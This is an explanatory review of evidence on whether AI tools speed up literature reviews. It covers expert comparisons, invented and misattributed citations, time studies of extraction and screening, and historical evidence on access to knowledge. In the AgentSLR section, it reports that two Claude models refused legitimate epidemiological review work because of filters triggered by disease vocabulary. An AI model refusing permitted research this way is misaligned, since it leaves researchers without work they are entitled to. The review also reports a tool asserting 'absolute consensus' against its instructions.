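GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, almost matched people at supporting its claims. It was much weaker at organising a field and suggesting what to study next, which may be the most valuable parts of a review for a researcher choosing a project. All the topics were in AI, so the results should apply to alignment better than results from medicine or meteorology.

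PaperQA2 and OpenScholar have done much better against experts. In 2024, Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on multiple-choice questions whose answers were in the body of a biology paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 got about 66% of all the questions right, and human experts with unrestricted internet access got about 68%. Excluding the questions that each declined to answer, PaperQA2 got about 85% right, compared with 74% for the experts. Its encyclopedia-style summaries also had fewer unsupported statements than the matching Wikipedia articles.

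Asai and colleagues published their OpenScholar results in *Nature* in 2026, but the models date from 2024. Experts compared AI answers to research questions with answers that other experts had written. They preferred the AI answer 51% of the time when it came from the small OpenScholar model, 32% when it came from GPT-4o alone, and 70% when it came from OpenScholar using GPT-4o. The retrieval system therefore made a larger difference than the choice of language model.

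### Why the verdicts differ

A system from 2024 beat experts while newer and stronger models lost to them, mainly because the tasks were different. PaperQA2 had to find a fact in a paper, and OpenScholar had to answer a fairly specific question. The systems in LitReview Arena had to describe a whole field, which involves deciding what matters and how it fits together.

The human writing used for comparison also differed. OpenScholar was compared with experts who wrote answers for the test, and their answers were shorter than OpenScholar's, which may have put them at a disadvantage. In LitReview Arena, the topics came from surveys that other papers had cited more than 50 times. If the human drafts were as good as those surveys, the AI systems were compared with months of work by people who had chosen to write about that field.

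Scores also depend on what a test counts as correct. A tool gets full marks on a multiple-choice question if it finds the one right answer. Jung and colleagues instead compared answers with a particular paragraph, so a true statement that the review does not mention lowers the score. The Cochrane authors could also read the full text of trials that the agents might have seen only as abstracts. When Al Kalbani and colleagues supplied every article in full, the tools' syntheses were largely accurate.

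Finally, judges disagree. Two experts scored those syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. One expert had led the original review, and the other studied severe storms but had not worked on the review.

| Tool | Articles cited | Lead author's average score | Other expert's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79 | 4.32 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 3.68 | 2.78 |
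| Codex | 27 | 3.34 | 2.92 |

The lead author preferred Claude Code by a wide margin, while the other expert slightly preferred Codex. The two gave the same score only 24% of the time. With only one judge, the result would have depended on which expert it was.

They did agree that the tools were more accurate than insightful, although the prompt gave many rules against unsupported claims and did not ask for interpretation. Both also objected to overconfidence. One tool wrote of "absolute consensus", even though the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources showed it. One synthesis also contained an error that a newcomer would find hard to notice. It described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the plume was originally defined as warm and dry.

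In LitReview Arena, AI judges' rankings of the systems correlated only moderately with the experts' rankings (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhao and colleagues raised the correlation to about 0.79 by calibrating a judge on the experts' choices.

For an alignment researcher, the favourable results apply best to narrow questions, such as the one about rating instructions, and the unfavourable ones to requests for an overview of a topic and its gaps. The tools may still suggest useful ideas when asked for an overview. In the Spanish plume test, Codex and Claude Code proposed research topics close to those the human review had recommended.

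### Invented citations

Language models became notorious for inventing references in 2023, when William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fake. The figure for GPT-4 was 18%, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025). In 2026, Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that both rarely invented citations, though some other models still did.

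The problem is therefore much smaller with a current model, but how much smaller depends on the model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test of ten commercial models that produced 69,557 citations. Keeping only citations that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. This filter probably favours famous papers, which several models are more likely to cite, so it would be a poor way to find neglected work.

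Tools that search also do better than models writing from memory. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five searches they scored or in the syntheses. They had excluded a sixth search, by NotebookLM, because it used the original review's data. That search included a non-existent article with an identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper.

Invented citations have nevertheless spread through published research. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four large collections of papers. Some real references don't match any database, so they measured the rise in the share of unmatched references since before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the share had risen by 0.39 percentage points on the preprint site arXiv, 0.27 in the medical archive PubMed Central and 1.91 on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. They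 estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

The fakes were spread thinly over many papers, so a reader cannot avoid them by ignoring a few bad authors. The usual checks also fail to remove most of them. An estimated 79% got past arXiv's moderators, and 85% of the fakes in a sample of biology preprints remained in the published journal versions.

An audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

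Both studies find that fabricated references are becoming more common, but they disagree on how common. If papers have about 50 references each, the *Lancet* audit's rate for early 2026 is roughly 1 fake per 10,000 references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 for the same archive several months earlier. The audit looked for individual references that were clearly fabricated, so it probably missed some. The larger estimate would include anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. The true rate is probably between the two.

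Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, described what prompted it in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used an AI tool to polish a commentary, and the tool added a fake reference. Topaz checked all the citations but missed the fake, which a journal editor later queried. The audit did not establish what caused the increase, and Topaz also blames paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and weak checks by journals. Review articles had 16.7 fakes per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers.

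Invented citations also appear in AI research papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had approved each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented citations at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

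Rates may be higher before peer review. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that 60 of 300 sampled submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, contained at least one AI hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three confirmed fakes at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

These counts describe what authors failed to check, and the models they used are often old now. Topaz says that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of mid-2025.

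### Real citations that do not support the claim

AI tools seem to cite real papers incorrectly more often than they invent papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tested seven language models on medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

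In the Spanish plume test, NotebookLM's synthesis contained two direct quotations and cited both incorrectly. It attributed one to a published article, with a page number that did not exist in the article, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. The other quotation had the wrong page number.

The format of the output affects how easily a researcher can catch such errors. When the tools put each quotation in a table next to its article and page number, a short program could check all of them against the PDFs. In the written syntheses, someone had to find and check each quotation by hand. A researcher who wants a summary could also ask for the table and run the same check first. That would catch altered quotations, but not a passing mention that the tool reports as a finding.

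## How much time do AI tools save on a real review?

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, ran with two government departments in early 2024. Two of the team's junior researchers each reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. The researcher who used AI tools took 90.5 hours, compared with 117.75 hours for the one who worked without AI, a speed-up of 1.3 times.

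The researchers had the same type of job and about two years' experience in it. They worked from the same brief, search terms and selection criteria, and recorded their hours by phase. The one using AI searched with free versions of Elicit and Consensus, had Claude 2 screen and summarise papers, and drafted text with Claude and ChatGPT. Both reviews were "rapid", covering about 20 studies in a few weeks instead of trying to find every relevant one. This makes them more similar to an alignment researcher's background reading than a full systematic review would be.

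| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning (searching and making a longlist) | 23 | 16 | 1.4 |
| Selection | 10 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Analysis of each paper | 34 | 15 | 2.3 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | 1.8 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 | 0.7 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | 1.3 |

### How a 2.3-fold gain became 1.3-fold

Analysis was 2.3 times faster with AI, but it made up only 29% of the hours in the unaided review. The 19 hours saved on analysis would alone have made the whole review 1.19 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. Faster scanning and synthesis saved another 21 hours, but selection and revisions took 12.75 hours longer, which cancelled almost a third of the savings.

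The AI-assisted researcher had a first draft after 63.5 hours, compared with 99.5 for the other, a speed-up of 1.6 times to that point. But senior staff and the government departments thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker. Its style was stilted and repetitive, and it tended to present each paper's findings in isolation. The other researcher had spent longer reading the papers and had connected them better. The AI-assisted researcher therefore had to spend some of the time saved in analysis on revision later. The reviewers also seem to have known which draft was which, and several were more suspicious of the AI-assisted one, so part of the extra revision may reflect their attitude to AI.

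AI saved little time in finding papers. Most of the time it saved was in reading and writing. Scanning and selection together took 33 hours without AI and 30 with it, including four hours that the AI-assisted researcher spent choosing tools. Selection alone took longer with AI. The unaided researcher cut a longlist of 77 studies to 20 in ten hours, while the AI-assisted researcher took 14 hours to cut 35 to 22. Egan and colleagues think the unaided researcher chose faster because that researcher already knew the papers better.

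The finished reviews were similar in quality, though only four studies appeared in both. Egan and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a 350-word brief and asked it to go straight to conclusions. Its answer was sensible but too general to be very useful.

### What one researcher per arm can support

With one person in each arm, nobody can separate the effect of AI from the difference between two people. Suppose the time equally experienced researchers take on the same review has a standard deviation of 20% of the average. The difference between two of them would then have a standard deviation of about 28%. The gap in this comparison was 26% of the average of the two totals. Even if AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about a third of the time.

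The true variation could easily be greater. The librarians in Bullers and colleagues' survey varied far more than that in the hours they spent on a review, though their tasks also differed. Egan and colleagues call their comparison a case study and say its results are not generalisable.

The study is still useful for showing how time can move from one phase to another, and why studies should time the whole job. But its tools are now very old. Current models would probably save more time on analysis, but it is less clear that they would avoid the extra revisions. In LitReview Arena, experts still clearly preferred the structure of human drafts, and structure was one of the weaknesses in the AI-assisted review.

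If the figure of 1.3 carried over to alignment, the effect on a whole project would be small. In the earlier example of a 100-day project with 20 days of literature work, it would save between four and five days.

### Extracting data with a human checker

The evidence on data extraction is stronger. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study within reviews, which is an experiment on review methods run inside ongoing reviews. It covered six systematic reviews, with 63 studies and 9,341 data items, and compared extraction by people alone with extraction by a version of Claude that a person then checked. The people who judged the results did not know which method had produced them.

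AI with a human checker reduced extraction time by a median of 41 minutes per study. It was 91.0% accurate (95% confidence interval 90.4% to 91.6%), compared with 89.0% (88.3% to 89.6%) for people alone. Major errors affected 2.5% of items with AI and 2.7% without it. The most common mistake, with or without AI, was missing an item.

This is better evidence of a speed-up than the UK comparison, because it covers many more papers and accuracy did not fall. However, the size of the speed-up can't be calculated without knowing how long extraction takes by hand. Saving 41 minutes is a speed-up of 1.5 if extraction normally takes two hours, but only 1.2 if it takes four. Gartlehner and colleagues also found it hard to track time consistently, so the 41 minutes is less certain than the accuracy figures.

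Human reviewers often extract different answers from the same paper, so a tool that disagrees with a person is not always wrong. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports that, in a review of 536 papers on computer models of COVID-19, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 74% of the answers on average.

### How much of the remaining time is checking

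*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* (Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues) tested a system on 20 articles about cancer treatments and separated the time the AI took from the time people spent checking its output.

| Method | Minutes per article | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | About 240 | 1 |
| AI with human checking | 64.5 | 3.7 |
| AI alone | 4.5 | 53 |

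Checking took 60 of the remaining 64.5 minutes, or 93%. A model ten times faster would save only four more minutes per article, while halving the checking time would save 30. The 60 minutes is also a quarter of the time people took to extract the data themselves, which matches the 0.25 used for verification in the earlier calculations.

Of the data points the system extracted, 98.2% were correct, and it found 96.6% of the data points that humans had extracted. But Kasireddy and colleagues had refined it on seven articles from the same four reviews, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar topic.

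It is also doubtful that anyone checked every value. The system extracted 117,889 data points. If they all came from the 20 test articles, that is about 5,900 per article, and someone with an hour for each article would have to check almost 100 a minute. Many were probably repeated or trivial entries, such as the study's name on every row. If not, the checkers must have looked at only a sample, and checking everything would have taken longer.

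These studies suggest that AI can save more time on papers with a lot of data to copy. Gartlehner and colleagues' reviews averaged about 148 items per study, far fewer than the cancer articles, and alignment papers rarely require nearly that many. Someone comparing sycophancy experiments might need ten facts from each paper, such as the model, the training method and the size of the effect. Judging whether two experiments measured the same thing could take much longer than copying those facts, and a more accurate extraction tool would not help much with that judgment.

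### The cost of setting up

Time-per-article figures usually leave out the work of choosing a tool and writing its instructions. The researcher in the UK comparison spent four hours deciding which tools to use, and found that small changes in wording could make a large difference. Aaron Tay's AI Search Evidence Wiki lists prompt development among the things that can offset the time AI saves.

Setup time matters less for large reviews. Suppose it takes 20 hours to write and test the instructions for an extraction tool. Kasireddy and colleagues' system saved about 175 minutes per article, so a team would recover the 20 hours after seven articles. Gartlehner and colleagues found a saving of 41 minutes per study, so it would take 30 studies at that rate.

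An alignment researcher who wants to compare ten papers would often do better to upload them to an ordinary AI tool and check the results than to build a special setup. A group that maintains a database of several hundred papers could justify much more preparation, especially if it can reuse the same instructions each month.

### The claim of reviews nearly 20 times faster

On 3 December 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* reported that academics at Oxford and Imperial College London claimed AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster. The claim almost certainly comes from *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), which has authors at both universities and gives a figure of 19.3.

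The paper describes AgentSLR, a system that finds papers on infectious diseases, screens them, extracts data and drafts a report. The researchers compared its work with reviews by a group at Imperial. The table shows the hours for an average review. AgentSLR used gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download.

| Stage | Articles | AgentSLR (hours) | People (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
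| Retrieving articles | 9,132 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Screening titles and abstracts | 9,132 | 1.6 | 114.2 |
| Converting PDFs to text | 9,132 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Screening full texts | 1,102 | 0.6 | 73.5 |
| Extracting data | 395 | 13.4 | 197.5 |
| Total | | 20.0 | 385.1 |

The machine times come from the system's logs, but the human times are estimates from a research associate who regularly works on these reviews. The associate estimated 30 to 60 seconds to screen an abstract, two to six minutes for a full text and a median of 30 minutes to extract data from an article. The researchers multiplied the midpoint of each range by the number of articles.

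The speed-up is 15.5 at the low ends of the ranges and 23 at the high ends. The estimate for extraction matters even more because it is half of the human total. If extraction took an hour per article instead of 30 minutes, the speed-up would be 29. Extraction took about four hours per article in Kasireddy and colleagues' study, so 30 minutes may be low for some kinds of review.

A larger problem is that the 20 hours don't include the human work of checking and correcting the results and turning the draft into a finished review. The figure of 19.3 is therefore like Kasireddy and colleagues' figure of 53 for AI alone, which fell to 3.7 once people checked the output.

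### Whether the fast review was good enough

AgentSLR's results needed checking. None of the five models tested averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.67 for the contents of extracted records. Six epidemiologists rated the gpt-oss-120b version from 1 to 7, where 4 meant usable with moderate supervision. It scored 4.2 for extracting facts about diseases (such as how quickly they spread), 3.9 for outbreaks and 2.8 for mathematical models of transmission. The epidemiologists judged most of the transmission models it extracted to be irrelevant.

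The human data had problems too, with invalid values in 4% to 23% of the entries on transmission models, depending on the disease. AgentSLR's entries had none because its software accepted only valid values, though those values could still be wrong.

People could help most at the start, by screening abstracts. When AI screened both the abstracts and the full texts, recall was 0.81. When people screened the abstracts and AI screened only the full texts, recall rose to 0.92. This matters because later steps rarely recover a relevant paper that screening has rejected.

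By a rough calculation, if people screened the abstracts, it would take them 114 hours. Checking the extracted data would add 49 hours, assuming it took a quarter of the time needed to extract the data by hand. Human work would fall from 385 hours to about 164, a factor of 2.4, while the machine ran in the background. Checking the full-text decisions and writing the review would reduce the gain further.

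The researchers treat the headline figure cautiously, calling it "conditional efficiency" and recommending that future work directly measure how much the system helps people. *AgentSLR*, their earlier abstract, made bolder claims, reporting a 58-fold speed-up and performance comparable to human researchers. The 58 comes from converting the same 20 and 385 hours into days. A person working eight hours a day would need 48 days, while the machine works around the clock and finishes in 0.83 of a day.

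A research group waiting for a review may care about calendar time, which is hard to predict from working hours. In the review of COVID-19 models, extraction from 536 papers lasted from February to December 2024. If two reviewers had each spent 30 minutes on every paper, it would have taken 536 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work for one person. Either extraction was much slower than that, or the reviewers spent most of those months on other things, a delay that a faster tool would not shorten.

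The 20 hours also exclude the time needed to find a model that would do the work. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused, which the researchers attribute to filters triggered by infectious disease vocabulary. An alignment group reviewing papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) or dangerous capabilities could run into similar refusals.

Other evaluations have also found large time savings and uneven quality. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* (2026) reports "substantial time savings", but the platforms kept between 46% and 100% of the relevant papers when screening abstracts. They also let through so many irrelevant papers that people had to review the results.

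*PRISMA-LLM* (2026) examined how researchers describe their own tests of language models for reviews. Of 118 papers whose overall verdict was purely positive, 52% reported at least one sign that the system was not reliable enough for its intended use. A reader who saw only the verdict could easily think the tool was ready to work alone.

### What users report

*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which ten researchers used AI tools on 19 reports for the UK Foreign Office between October 2024 and April 2025. Most of the reports were rapid evidence reviews, which are allotted six working days each. The tools were a general chatbot, an AI research assistant and a program for managing systematic reviews.

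Researchers in the pilot commented on each report and rated the tools from 1 to 5 in three polls, but the pilot did not measure hours. Speed got the highest rating in every poll. In the last poll, speed scored 4.0 and quality scored 2.9. Of the comments on speed, 44% were positive, 50% mixed and 6% negative.

The chatbot seemed fastest but did not do the best work. Of the comments on its speed, 63% were positive, compared with only 13% of those on its quality. For the research assistant, both figures were 33%. These percentages come from only eight or nine reports per tool, so the difference could be due to chance. People may also have judged speed by how quickly an answer appeared, without counting the time needed to fix it.

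The fixed budgets make the effect on time harder to see, because researchers may have used any time they saved to improve the report. To measure the gain, the pilot would have needed similar reports written without AI and blind scoring of both sets.

*AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (Avis et al., 2026), a summary of the pilot, concludes that the tools were most useful for getting to know a subject and less useful for complex questions. An alignment researcher could therefore benefit most when moving into an unfamiliar area, where they would also be least able to recognise a mistake.

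### A trial for tools that keep changing

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce systematic reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, and most reported saving time. But people often abandoned the tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well the tools worked.

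Cochrane designed a study, led by Gerald Gartlehner, to compare AI tools with the usual human methods on roughly 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, covers screening titles and abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. The researchers will measure the time spent on each task, as well as accuracy, ease of use and whether a tool gives the same answer when run again.

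Ordinary trials are too slow to keep up with AI tools. Gartlehner and colleagues' study of data extraction used three versions of Claude, and newer models had replaced all of them by the time the results came out. CESAR instead uses an adaptive platform design, which medical researchers used to test several COVID-19 treatments in a single trial. It starts with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and has five more in reserve. The researchers can drop a tool that does badly and add a new one without starting again.

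The tools also share a control group, so testing all seven takes eight groups instead of the 14 needed for separate trials, where each tool would have its own group working by hand. This is a large saving when the control group consists of skilled people doing slow work.

A shared control group can bias the results when researchers add tools at different times. Suppose they add a tool for the last five of 15 reviews, and these happen to have shorter, clearer papers than the first ten. The tool would look faster than it is if the researchers compared it with people working on all 15. Comparing it only with people working on the same five would avoid this but leave much less data. Companies also update their products often, so results for one tool may cover several versions.

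Cochrane says CESAR is the first study to try to measure how much mistakes by AI tools change a review's findings and conclusions, and this may be its most useful result. Most studies count every wrong value, but many wrong values don't change the conclusion. If CESAR can show which ones do, reviewers could focus on checking those and spend less time on checking, the most time-consuming task that remains.

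Its results will apply best to work like updating an existing review, where the question, selection criteria and list of earlier studies are already in place. These give a tool a clear task and good examples to follow. An alignment group that keeps a running review of sycophancy research would have them each time it added new papers. A researcher new to the topic would still have to decide what to ask and which papers mattered.

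## Does easier access to knowledge speed up a whole field?

Trials of librarians and AI tools measure the effect on one person or one review. The effect on a whole field could be larger, because a single paper can help many researchers, or smaller, because researchers have limited time to read each other's work. Economists have studied this through natural experiments, in which an event suddenly changes what some researchers can read while similar researchers' access stays the same. The opening of patent libraries in American towns and the loss of foreign journals during the First World War both changed access to original documents. A randomised experiment tested synthesis instead, by adding short summaries of published work to Wikipedia articles.

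### Patent libraries

Before the internet, an American inventor who wanted to search the full text of patents had to visit the Patent Office in Washington or one of the few libraries that held copies. There were 20 such libraries in 1975. The Patent Office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) uses the spread of these libraries to estimate how much access to patents helps inventors.

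One study compared the areas within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 libraries in the same states that held other government documents. In the five years after a patent library opened, patenting nearby rose by 3.2 patents a year per 100,000 people relative to the comparison areas, an increase of 18%. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 8% to 20%. The main estimate has a standard error of 1.5 patents, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 35%.

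The main threat to this result is that towns might have acquired a patent library just as local invention was about to rise sharply. However, patenting followed similar trends in the two groups of areas before the libraries opened, and the timing of the openings seems to have depended a lot on chance. Libraries had to apply, and some librarians said that one attraction was the annual training seminar in Washington. Honolulu got its patent library before San Francisco did. Inventors also don't seem to have simply moved closer to the new libraries, because patenting did not fall significantly around the nearest comparison libraries.

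The gains were largest in chemistry, where a patent often shows the exact structure of a molecule. In an earlier survey by Dietmar Harhoff, inventors in chemistry estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours, while those in electrical engineering estimated only three. More than half of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but had already appeared in patents elsewhere. The number of patents with words new to American patenting did not increase. The libraries therefore seem to have helped people build on ideas from other places, but there is no sign that they led to more entirely new ideas.

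Finding a single document can be worth a lot. From 1974, the drug company Pfizer tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic, and by 1980 it was close to giving up. While reviewing documents at the Patent Office, its chemists found a patent from the Yugoslav company Pliva for a molecule with the properties they wanted. They modified the molecule and applied for their own patent within six months after Pliva's was published. Sales of the resulting drug, Zithromax, peaked at $2 billion a year. Furman and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it is not typical.

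The libraries were also cheap. In a survey from 1991 and 1992, they reported spending an average of about $57,000 a year on patent services, including salaries. The average area had 725,000 people, so it would have gained about 23 patents a year, at a cost to the library of roughly $2,500 each. This excludes what the inventors spent.

Each library also had to train staff to help visitors search, so the 18% combines the effect of the documents with the effect of a literature specialist. In a 2018 version of the paper, Furman and colleagues reported that the boost disappeared after the internet arrived. The programme's librarians still help people search, so some of the boost should have remained if their help had been the main benefit. This suggests that the documents mattered more, although people who could search from home may have stopped visiting and so no longer got the librarians' help.

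### The loss of foreign journals after 1914

The First World War cut access to knowledge by splitting the leading scientific countries into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the disruption using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue when it arrived. The German *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 in 1917. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Allied scientists then boycotted German colleagues until 1926, and the German chemistry journal was still arriving about 100 days late in the early 1920s.

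The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer papers, rather than that they refused to cite them out of patriotism.

To estimate the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with those in fields that had relied on research from their own country. Before the war, US biochemists depended heavily on German work, and 32% of their citations to leading research went to the enemy camp, compared with 6% for US biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the full sample published about one paper in these journals every four years, so each person would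 lose roughly one paper a decade.

The war could have reduced output in other ways, such as by drawing scientists into weapons research. The results held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, who did most of that work, and when they allowed each field in each camp to have its own trend. However, they could not separate the effect of journals arriving late from the effect of scientists meeting less often, so the 30% includes both. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

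Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research, as measured by citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. This supports the idea that a short list of the right papers helps a researcher more than high recall. But the top 1% was identified by citations the papers received later, so a specialist choosing among this month's papers has to guess which ones will matter.

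Anyone with internet access can already get most papers in seconds, so improving access further is unlikely to produce a 30% gain. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to access is now identifying the frontier among the millions of papers published every year. Literature specialists and AI tools are meant to help with this, but Iaria and colleagues' data cannot show how much they help. For alignment researchers, the closest modern equivalent of a blocked journal may be work that AI companies keep internal, which no search tool can find.

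### Adding summaries to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's readers already have internet access, so an experiment on Wikipedia can test what a summary adds. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) paid PhD students $100 per article to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The articles were about 240 words long and cited two or three academic papers on average.

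Thompson and Hanley then measured whether the wording of papers in 50 chemistry journals became more similar to that of the uploaded articles than to that of the articles they had held back. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period starting three months after it. They used cosine similarity, the formula behind semantic search, but applied it to word frequencies.

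The uploaded articles changed about one in every 830 meaningful words in later papers, or about five words in a typical chemistry paper of 3,900 words. This is an average over thousands of papers, most of which had little to do with any given article's topic. The effect was larger in papers closer to the topic.

The effect was statistically significant in introductions, results and conclusions, but not in methods sections. The estimate for methods was about half the size of the one for introductions, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true effects could be equal. If the difference is real, chemists may have used the articles to explain their work and not to plan it, or they may have designed most of the experiments before the articles appeared, since the study followed papers for only nine months.

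Papers cited in the uploaded articles received about 21% more citations than papers cited in the held-back articles, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, readers may have followed the references to important work, or they may have copied the references without reading them.

Thompson and Hanley also ran a second round with 45 econometrics articles, but these had too few readers to show whether they had an effect. The chemistry articles had over thirty times as many views. Summaries need readers, and a specialist inside a team has them from the start. The chemistry articles had their largest effect on papers from the richest countries. One possible reason is that readers need access to journals to make full use of a summary, in which case summaries add to the value of access and don't replace it. Another is that the topics came from courses at leading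 universities in rich countries.

Thompson and Hanley calculate that Wikipedia articles spread knowledge about 2,000 times more cheaply than traditional methods such as conferences. They divide the cost by the number of words that changed in later papers, which treats all changed words as equally valuable, but a chemist who borrows a phrase for an introduction has not necessarily worked any faster. The experiment is strong evidence that scientists use free summaries, but it did not measure how fast they worked. Thompson and Hanley also used citations as a rough test of the quality or influence of the scientists' research, and found no evidence of a difference between later papers related to the uploaded articles and those related to the held-back ones.

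### When more papers slow a field down

Better access may help each researcher publish more, but every new paper also competes with the others for attention. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), by Johan Chu and James Evans, describes how this could hold a field back. In fields that publish very many papers, citations concentrate on work that is already well known. New papers rarely become highly cited, and those that do seldom gain attention gradually. New papers are also less likely to disrupt existing work, which happens when later researchers cite a new paper instead of the ones it built on.

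Limited reading time could explain this. The academics in Tenopir and colleagues' survey read about 250 articles a year. At that rate, someone could read a quarter of the papers in a field that publishes 1,000 a year and judge for themselves which were good, but only one in 200 in a field that publishes 50,000. In the larger field, they would have to rely on signs such as a famous author or a high citation count. They would tend to cite the papers that everyone else knows, and could easily miss a good paper by an unknown author.

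A field's size may not be the cause. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that they cannot rule out the passage of time as an explanation. A young field might try many approaches until it finds a productive one, and then grow because that approach works. Citations would become concentrated as the field grew, even though the growth did no harm.

There can be too many reviews as well, even though reviews should ease the problem by condensing many papers into one. Schofield (2026), in *Systematic reviews are publishing us out of a job*, reports that the number of systematic reviews in PubMed rose from 1,432 in 2000 to an estimated 29,073 in 2019. That is a twentyfold rise, compared with 2.6-fold for PubMed publications as a whole. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published 38 systematic reviews of the drug remdesivir, although there were only four major trials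 to review.

This is an opinion article, and some repetition is useful because a second review can catch mistakes in the first, but the 38th review probably added little. The growth in reviews to 2019 also came before current AI tools. Schofield attributes the glut of reviews to the high cost of collecting new data and to the citations that reviews attract. Tools that make reviews faster to write could add to the glut unless researchers use the time they save for experiments.

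A review can still be very valuable when nobody has done a proper one. Schofield cites single-session debriefing, which people routinely received after traumatic events. A Cochrane review in 2002 found no evidence that it prevented post-traumatic stress disorder and some signs that it made things worse. British guidelines then advised against using it routinely. An alignment group that employs someone to write summaries would probably gain most by having them cover questions that have no good summary yet.

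### AI use and scientific output

Large studies of AI's effect on science define "AI use" differently. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for papers written with a language model's help. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for papers that used AI as a research method, for example to classify images or predict a material's properties.

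| | AI help with writing (Kusumegi) | AI as a research method (Hao) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers studied | 2.1 million preprints, 2018 to mid-2024 | 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, 1980 to 2025 |
| Sign of AI use | Word frequencies in the abstract | Subject matter of the title and abstract |
| Output of AI users | 36% to 60% higher | 3.02 times as high |
| Range of work | More books and newer, less-cited papers among references | Topics cover 4.6% less ground |

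To detect AI writing, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the words it used with those in the originals. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract resembled the model's style. They then compared how output changed for adopters and for similar scientists who had not adopted AI. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology site bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

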